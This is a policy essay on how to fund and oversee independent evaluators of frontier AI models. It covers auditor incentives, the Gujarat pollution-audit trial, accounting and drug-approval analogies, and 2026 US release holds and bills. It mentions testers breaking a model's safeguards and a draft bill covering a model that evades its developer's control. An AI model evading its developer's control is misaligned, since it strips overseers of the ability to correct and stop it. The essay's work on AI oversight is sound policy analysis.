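Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in a model, and the developer is a client worth $10 million in future fees. If the evaluator reports the problem honestly, there is a 50 per cent chance that it loses the client, so honesty has an expected cost of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million. If it instead calls the problem minor, there is a 5 per cent chance that it is found out and pays a $20 million penalty, so leniency has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would be lenient, because leniency costs $4 million less on average.

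These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to keep evaluators honest through punishment alone. For honesty to cost less than dishonesty, the chance of getting caught would have to rise above 25 per cent, or the penalty above $100 million, which most evaluators couldn't pay.

If an outside body assigns the evaluator to the developer for a fixed fee, the developer can't dismiss the evaluator. An honest report then costs the evaluator nothing, while a lenient one still costs it $1 million. The table also includes a case where outsiders repeat a random 20 per cent of evaluations and catch every lenient report among them, which raises the chance of a lenient report being caught to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 per cent.

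| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires, no re-checks | $5 million | $1 million | Leniency, by $4 million |
| Developer hires, 20% re-checked | $5 million | $4.8 million | Leniency, by $0.2 million |
| Outside body assigns, no re-checks | $0 | $1 million | Honesty, by $1 million |
| Outside body assigns, 20% re-checked | $0 | $4.8 million | Honesty, by $4.8 million |

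Assigning evaluators works only if the developer has no other way to punish them. A developer might also buy $10 million of consulting from the same firm. If no one re-checks the firm's evaluation, and a harsh one carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the consulting work, leniency is again more profitable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

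### The trial in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on these incentives comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The scheme had several safeguards that reformers often recommend. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

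*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

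Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points, and they reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. So the new system changed how auditors behaved and didn't just replace bad auditors with good ones. The trial suggests that better incentives could overcome most of whatever bias these auditors had, although psychologists had argued that auditors closely involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they want to.

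The plants responded too, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

### How much carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even if someone re-checked the work, as in the second row of the table above. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

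Re-checking an AI evaluation is easier than re-checking a factory's emissions in one respect, because emissions change from day to day, while a developer can save the exact version of the model that the evaluator tested. A second team can rerun the automated tests and expect similar scores. Expert attacks on safeguards are harder to repeat, because two skilled teams may get different results even if both are honest. Judgements about alignment are harder still to check, because there is no measurement to compare them with. An evaluator under pressure is probably more likely to leave out an awkward test or interpret an ambiguous transcript charitably than to invent a score, and a re-check that copied its methods would miss both problems.

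Random assignment also works better with a large pool of evaluators. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model well. With four qualified evaluators and a developer that releases four models a year, each evaluator would have a 68 per cent chance of being assigned to that developer at least once a year. The developer could then respond to a harsh report by replying slowly and giving minimal access the next time. Specialisation makes the pool smaller, because a team that is excellent on biological risk may be useless for a cyber evaluation.

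The new system also didn't get more plants to take part. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule covered them. In a voluntary AI scheme, one missing developer could matter more than all the others. The trial therefore strongly supports taking the choice and payment of evaluators away from developers, but it doesn't show how to get developers to accept this.

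### Credit ratings, the 737 MAX and accounting

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Errors about the housing market explain some of the downgrades, but researchers have also found signs of commercial pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Nguyen and colleagues call ratings paid for by the rated company the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations.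 Moody's gave its ratings despite having a century-old reputation to protect, so a young AI evaluator's concern for its reputation is unlikely to be enough to keep it independent.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that official authority doesn't make someone independent of an employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let selected Boeing employees approve parts of the aircraft on its behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. A congressional investigation obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents in these roles reported undue pressure.

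A government short of AI experts could deputise developers' own safety researchers in the same way. They would know the models well, but the developer would still decide their pay and promotion, and the government would lose the practice it needs to notice their mistakes. Developers' staff can supply and explain evidence, but someone else should make the finding.

Accounting is more encouraging, because it separated the people who write the rules from the firms that apply them. Gadinis describes how accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. It remained a club until the SEC, the US securities regulator, refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments,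 but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, the US Congress also created a body to inspect auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the SEC, decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the audits and can fine the auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. Judging by the Gujarat figures, regular changes alone might have done little, since auditors there had to rotate too.

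The PCAOB's staff reported in 2024 that in 46 per cent of the audits they had inspected the year before, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Oversight can also be corrupted. In 2018 prosecutors charged former employees of the board and of the accounting firm KPMG over a scheme to give the firm secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. An AI body that re-checks evaluations would need to keep its own list of planned checks very secure.

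### What METR and Apollo Research accept

Two of the best-known AI evaluators have opposite policies on taking developers' money. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier companies. METR's founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, described an earlier, looser policy of accepting money from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule excludes many potential donors who understand METR's work and can afford to support it.

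Despite the rule, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But few organisations could raise that much, and a field that relied on donors would grow only as fast as their interest did. Donors also have their own views about which risks matter.

METR still accepts free tokens from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder listed free model access as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The free computing is a smaller problem than the access. METR could have paid for the $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied for its investigation, which equal less than 1 per cent of METR's new commitments, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them future access.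 In the worked example, the evaluator would have much the same incentive if it received access instead of the $10 million in fees.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the other approach. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest from the relevant evaluation. Charging a market price lets an evaluator grow with demand, and a developer that pays full price can't present the work as a favour. But the developer can still decide whether to hire the evaluator again based on what it reports.

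Other professions limit this pressure by treating a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it pays more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. A firm that worked equally for six frontier developers and nobody else would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each, and so exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, at least at first, or that evaluators could take on other clients. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

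### Pooling the money

A levy would come closest to the Gujarat system. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund, and a separate body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. The cost would be modest. Salaries for the body of 65 staff described earlier came to about $26 million a year. If computing, security and offices doubled that, six developers splitting the total equally would each pay less than $9 million a year.

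Deciding how much each developer should pay toward the levy is harder. Equal shares would burden the smallest developer most, while shares based on revenue might make the fund depend on one or two companies. If the levy were voluntary, a large contributor could threaten to leave after a bad report, so the law would have to require payment. A levy also wouldn't give evaluators access to the models, and whoever assigns the evaluators would be an obvious target for lobbying.

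Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but don't yet recommend one. Insurers have good reason to want accurate evaluations because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But their losses are capped at the policy limit, so they have much less reason to pay for tests of disasters that would cost far more. Each customer would rather let another customer pay for an evaluation that benefits them all.

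Nguyen and colleagues' plan to fund safety standards separately, without industry money, should prevent a developer from paying for a standard that its own model happens to meet. But in practice, governments or foundations would then have to fund the standards. The people who write them will also need advice from the developers' experts, who can influence a standard without paying for it. Accounting uses a compromise, with a foundation between the industry and the standards board, which might be easier to finance.

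Separate budgets also help with disagreements about what to test. A body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear would neglect privacy and other public concerns, so Nguyen and colleagues want protected funding for assessments of people's rights. Without it, that work would probably be cut first when money ran short.

The plan to tie each developer's funding to guaranteed access addresses METR's problem directly. But an evaluator that complained about poor access might then risk its income too, which gives it a reason to tolerate delays and missing records. To avoid this, developers could pay several years' funding in advance into an account they don't control, and lose the money if an arbitrator found that they had broken the agreement. They would probably promise less if a breach cost them that much. The contract would also have to specify response times and types of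 record, because "access" could mean just a login.

### Accrediting evaluators

Accreditation is meant to keep bad evaluators out of the market. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates for specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. They would still let people without the qualification do limited technical work under an accredited lead. They hope this will help recruit academics, because only a few hundred people worldwide seem to work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety. The entry requirements need to be strict enough for a certificate to mean something, but not so strict that there are too few evaluators.

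California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of the auditing bills described earlier. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as able to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to open its register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, unregistered people can't carry out the audits the bill covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

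OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California might end up with a separate regime. Gadinis objected that California had arranged to register inspectors before anyone had written a standard for them to apply. The standard is still missing, but the register doesn't open for more than two years, which leaves time to write one.

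A more basic limit of accreditation is that it shows what evaluators can do without changing what they gain from being lenient. In the Gujarat trial, the auditors had the required degrees and certificates, but nearly a third of their ordinary audits still contained false reports of compliance. An accreditation scheme therefore also needs someone to check the work afterwards.

### An auditor of auditors

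Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to do that checking. It would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. The non-profit could also ask a second auditor to repeat an evaluation with the same access. Ideally, most of its board would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, though Brundage and colleagues ask only for "significant representation". Nguyen and colleagues warn that a majority of public members isn't enough. FINRA's board has such a majority, but critics worry that the members' own interests can shift over time and distract the board from the public's priorities.

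The main cost is staff. Repeating even six evaluations a year would take about 16 full-time people, hired from the same small pool that the evaluators recruit from. The overseer might also prefer methods it can easily inspect, and auditors would then learn to produce tidy records when they should be looking for unfamiliar failures. Repeating randomly selected evaluations, with staff free to choose their own tests, would reduce that risk.

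Such a body would need a law to give it real power, and no such federal law is in sight. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines. Clayton ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised the accounting version of this system. None of the commitments the companies made in December provides for anyone to inspect their auditors.

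In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for independent reviews of published audits. Reviewers could check whether an audit discloses its limits and what the auditor had access to, and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These reviews could start at once and would cost little, but a reviewer without access to private evidence could judge only how well the auditor had explained its work. Some of the money would also come from the companies whose audits were being reviewed.

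### When a government pays

Public money replaces pressure from developers with pressure from ministers or the president. The American testing centre's silence since June shows how quickly this can happen, and moving the work to a private body would only partly prevent it. The PCAOB is a private body, but the SEC approves its budget and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed its chair in 2021. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a determined White House could probably influence an AI version of the board through the SEC's commissioners.

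METR's government income is small by comparison. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and AISI is one of its funders. Neither arrangement gives a government control over METR, but a disagreement between METR and AISI about a model would be slightly more awkward than if they had no financial tie. METR says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove in the reports they affect, which at least lets readers take them into account.

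An evaluator could apply the same limit to governments as to companies, so that none supplied more than, say, 15 per cent of its income. It would then need at least seven funders, so a country could not use this approach to build up a national evaluator quickly. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight board, which would make it harder for any one government to capture the board. But the United States might not share classified findings with a board that other countries helped to choose, and members from rival governments could block one another.

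An endowment would free the evaluator from depending on a payer every year. At a return of 4 per cent after inflation, an endowment of about $1.3 billion would provide $52 million a year indefinitely. That is a large gift, though a one-off levy on the industry could raise it. However, nobody could cut the budget of an endowed evaluator that had become careless or out of date, so it would need outside inspection even more than one that had to earn its money.

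## Turning findings into decisions about release

Even an evaluator with secure funding can only report what it finds. Someone else, currently the developer in most cases, decides whether to release the model. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI chose how to repair them and when to launch. Laws could give other people varying degrees of control over the decision, up to requiring a licence for every public release.

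### From private advice to a licence

| Consequence | Who has to show what | How a developer can contest it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The evaluator has to persuade the developer | By ignoring it | Nobody outside learns that the developer ignored it |
| Publication | The evaluator needs evidence it can print | Corrections beforehand, a reply afterwards | The useful details are secret, or no reader can act on them |
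| Escalation to the board or a ministry | The evaluator has to show a serious problem that managers left open | Managers argue their case to the same people | The board or the minister wants the launch too |
| Required fix | An official has to show a specific fault, then the developer has to show that it is gone | A request for reconsideration, then a court | The repair stops only the attack everyone knows about |
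| Delay | An official has to show an open question that more time would answer | An expiry date and a quick review | Arbitrary extensions, or a deadline that passes before the tests end |
| Block | The government has to show that the model is too dangerous | A court | The proof comes too late, or the motive is political |
| Licence | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough | An appeal inside the agency, then a court | A rubber stamp, or a long queue |

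Private advice to developers costs little and needs no agreed legal standard. The repairs that British and American testers have prompted so far came from such advice. It is least useful when the developer doesn't want it.

California relies more on publication. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities and catastrophic risks before releasing or modifying it. It must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. A developer that published alarming results and released the model anyway would still comply with these provisions. Publication works only if customers, insurers or legislators read the report and can act on it.

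Escalation means reporting a finding to someone with authority over the launch. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, a private verifier that judged a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The deadline is short, but the duty starts only once the verifier has concluded that the risk is both catastrophic and imminent. A verifier that thought a disaster fairly likely within a year or two would not have to make a referral.

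When an official orders a fix, the hard part is showing that it worked. With GPT-5.5, for example, AISI was unable to test the final safeguards. The official should therefore name the fault, specify who will retest it, and block the model's release until the retest is done.

If a government can delay a release for testing, much depends on what happens when the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that would make testing compulsory but let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. It argues that this requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A developer could avoid testing by launching when a small testing centre was busy. If developers had to wait until officials finished, however long that took, slow testing would hold up releases and officials would have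 little reason to hurry. A law could instead allow one extension, with written reasons from a named official, and require a judge's approval for any more.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to separate findings from decisions. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), private verifiers may eventually help examine developers, but only the government can impose binding consequences. The government can also intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review. This division seems right for decisions to block a release or delay it for a long time. Whoever stops a product worth billions has to weigh its benefits and answer to the public, and machine-learning researchers have no special skill in either. But an official can overrule a good finding for bad reasons. Requiring the official to publish those reasons alongside the evaluator's conclusion would at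 least make doing so embarrassing.

### Drug approval and the burden of proof

Under American law, a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. The company runs and pays for the trials. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market, and officials don't have to prove that it would hurt anyone. A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

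The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* draws on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. It contrasts the FDA's system of approval before sale with the usual American approach to AI, in which regulators step in after harm has occurred. Investigations often begin with a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside researcher, so the people with the least money do the hardest work, and a remedy may come too late to help. Requiring approval before sale shifts that work to the manufacturer.

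Other parts of the system would also suit AI. FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on "end points", the results that will count as success for a given disease. AI developers and evaluators could likewise agree before testing on which results would stop a launch. The FDA can also make a company document its reasoning throughout development, because the company needs the agency's approval. An AI evaluator with that power would get many of the records that the embedded pilots had to negotiate for. And since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, whereas the White House has not made public even the rules of its 2026 testing framework.

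Drug law has a rule similar to one for internal deployment. Before a company tries an experimental drug on people, it must send the FDA its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. A developer could give similar notice before letting its staff use a new model that has access to the company's systems.

The FDA also weighs harm against benefit. Patients may accept side effects from a cancer drug that nobody would accept from a cold remedy. An AI agency that looked only at danger would have to refuse any model that was good at finding software flaws, including one that defenders badly needed. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes an approach comparable to the FDA's, based on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But most of a drug's side effects fall on the people who hope it will cure them. The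 victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, so a large benefit to customers doesn't settle whether the risk to everyone else is fair.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what the maker would have to prove. A drug treats a named disease, and a trial can recruit people who have it, while a frontier model has no single use to test. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of private verifiers concedes that testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". If the developer has the burden of proof and nobody knows what would meet it, the agency must either refuse every system or accept extensive paperwork in place of proof.

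The FDA has partly solved a similar problem with surrogate end points, short-term measurements that stand in for slower outcomes. A shrinking tumour, for example, can count as evidence for a drug before anyone knows whether patients will live longer. The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard could serve as a similar measure for AI. But doctors can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while nobody has been able to check how those hours relate to real catastrophes. For now, it would be reasonable to require developers to prove narrower claims, such as that their safeguards withstand a set amount of expert attack, that their models can't complete certain tasks, and that their weights are well protected.

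The AI Now Institute puts the FDA's 2024 budget at $7.2 billion, about 700 times the American testing centre's $10 million, although the FDA's budget covers food and medical devices as well as drugs. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for compulsory vetting before release, as for medicines, and says the centre has too little money to assess models systematically. The AI Now Institute also lists obstacles that money wouldn't remove. Someone has to define which products the agency covers, courts may treat some restrictions on AI as restrictions on speech, and industry may gain influence over its regulator. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's work since 1992. Politicians can also interfere, as in 2011, when the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to make emergency contraception easier to buy.

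### When the test is wrong

Any rule for holding models back will hold back some safe ones. Suppose that 2 of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average, the test flags 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If the agency holds every flagged model, it holds about 11, and only 14 per cent of them (1.6 ÷ 11.4) are dangerous.

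The test is still useful, since a model that passes has about a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.4 ÷ 88.6), down from 2 per cent before the test. But safe models far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a modest error rate among the safe models means that most alarms are false.

The burden of proof therefore matters a lot. If the government has to show that a flagged model is more likely than not to be dangerous, 14 per cent falls far short, and the model is released despite that risk. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, about six safe models are delayed for every dangerous one. Neither outcome is attractive, but an agency can avoid choosing between them by treating a failed test as a reason to run another.

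The next table adds a second test under different rules. It assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Safe models held, per 100 tested | Dangerous models held | Dangerous models released | Share of held models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Hold only after failing two equally good tests | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 57% |
| Hold after failing either of the two | 18.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
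| Follow a failed first test with a better one (catches 95%, wrongly flags 5%) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 76% |

Giving the flagged models a second test that is only as good as the first clears most of the safe ones, but it also lets through some dangerous models that the first test caught. A better second test lets through far fewer dangerous models. It is practical because the agency has to run it on only about 11 models in 100, so the second test should have more experts, deeper access and longer attempts.

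A second test can't catch the 0.4 dangerous models that passed the first unless the agency also retests a sample of the models that passed. A second test that used the same environment or AI grader as the first would mostly repeat its errors, so a different team should run it with different methods.

Suppose that holding a model's release for two weeks while the second test runs costs $100 million in lost sales and in benefits that users don't get. Holding 9.8 safe models to catch 1.6 dangerous ones then costs $980 million. If the second test sorts them perfectly, the holds are worthwhile as long as each dangerous model would have done more than about $610 million of damage. With a 12-week hold at the same weekly cost, that threshold rises to almost $3.7 billion.

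Several American proposals define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. With the invented figures used here, a two-week hold would be worthwhile for damage just over the financial threshold, but a 12-week hold would not. That favours a short hold that begins automatically after a failed test, and a longer one only if a second test fails too. A hold may cost society less than it costs the developer, since some customers will buy later or from a rival. But officials will mostly hear from the developer, because it knows exactly how much it is losing, and the people the hold protects don't know they are being protected.

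All of this depends on how many models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, the same test would flag 24, and two-thirds of those would be dangerous. The share of dangerous models may well rise as models become more capable, so a test that raises mostly false alarms now could become much more informative without any improvement. If an agency published how often its second tests confirmed its first, outsiders could estimate that share and judge whether the holds were too long.

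### The withdrawals of June 2026

The American government held back two companies' models in June 2026 without a public standard or a published second test. The administration had opposed AI regulation when it took office. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* attributes the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

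On 12 June, ten days after Executive Order 14409 promised a voluntary system, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Fable. A developer can't easily tell which customers are foreign, which may be why the export controls led to a full withdrawal. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

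On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release, but that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

By the definitions above, Anthropic faced a block and OpenAI faced a delay. The testing centre had reportedly paused its public reports by then, so outsiders couldn't compare either decision with the centre's results. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Politico. He blamed officials for being dismissive of the risks earlier, which he said had left the government without the preparatory work or experts it needed for such decisions.

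In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. It contrasts the order's promise not to create a licence with what happened to the two companies. Two think tanks had reached this view sooner. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described an involuntary approval regime. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". The view therefore doesn't seem to be partisan.

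The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that the order creates no licence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* noted in June that the White House still said AI should not be regulated, even as it intervened company by company. Supporters of the new approach say oversight has to keep up with models' abilities and stop threats to national security before they emerge. Their argument has some merit. Both interventions responded to particular models, the one against Anthropic ended within three weeks, and a government that believed a model could do grave harm would be wrong to wait for Congress.

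Still, whatever the order says, a developer planning its next launch has to consider what the government did last time. The system therefore has the main effect of a licence, making companies seek approval first, but lacks protections such as published criteria, a deadline and a route of appeal. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that the order could not lawfully have created compulsory permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Export controls avoided this problem because a statute already authorised them. OpenAI's agreement also avoided it, because a company that accepts a request has no order to challenge.

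The James Madison Institute objects to this kind of power in general. If a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return, perhaps reasonable ones at first and later ones that restrict speech. The danger is greatest when the criteria for approval are unwritten. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for a decision and let a judge check them would reduce this bargaining but not end it, because a company with a launch date may prefer a private concession to a public lawsuit.

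### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
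|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block | The commerce secretary | The Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| Normal rule for release | Models must meet government safety standards | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |
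| When the powers begin | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Testing needs working verifiers first | Testing needs working verifiers first |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so the Act could have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The centre's powers would also go well beyond deciding on releases. It could limit how fast a company's models gained capability and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

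It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described civil penalties for violations and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The main practical problem would be staffing. Putting four evaluators in each of six companies would take 24 people, a large part of a centre with a few dozen employees, and more people would be needed outside to check their findings.

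Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three, it is the closest to drug approval, because a model would need permission before release. It would also do the most to relieve the government of having to prove a model dangerous before a deadline, and it would turn June's informal practice into law. The regulator would have to say what evidence is enough, which is the main difficulty with the FDA comparison. If the regulator is vague, the private verifiers will in effect decide.

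The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Trahan in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed that version still in committee in early September, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Under the July version, large developers only had to hire a competent outsider to check that they followed their own safety framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Only very large developers needed a licensed verifier to judge whether their practices were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that these orders could apply to models in internal use, but its main criticism is that the Act assigned large duties without properly establishing the office that would carry them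 out.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, points to another imbalance: officials could see a great deal but act only on very large events. In the error example, a first test that leaves a 14 per cent chance of danger probably wouldn't justify an order based on imminent catastrophe, so the developer could release the model while officials ran a better test. A power to impose a single two-week hold on weaker evidence would fill this gap and be far less drastic than an emergency order.

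#### How much proof an emergency should take

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic itself has circulated. The government could block a model only for a risk both foreseeable and imminent, and only if the damage could exceed $1 billion or more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

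Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Responding to the reports, Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. The company has an obvious interest in limiting the power the government used against it that month, though it is also entitled to ask what the limits are.

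The size of the harm is a defensible threshold. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act defined catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it required a "foreseeable and material" risk. "Imminent" is a much harder test to meet. A model that gave real help to someone making a pathogen might lead to an attack a year later, and the government would have to argue that a year counts as imminent. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, it would make more sense to ask whether the release itself is imminent and irreversible.

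The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That would help with models already in use, which a decision about release can't affect. In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The main dispute was over who should run the tests, according to Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026).

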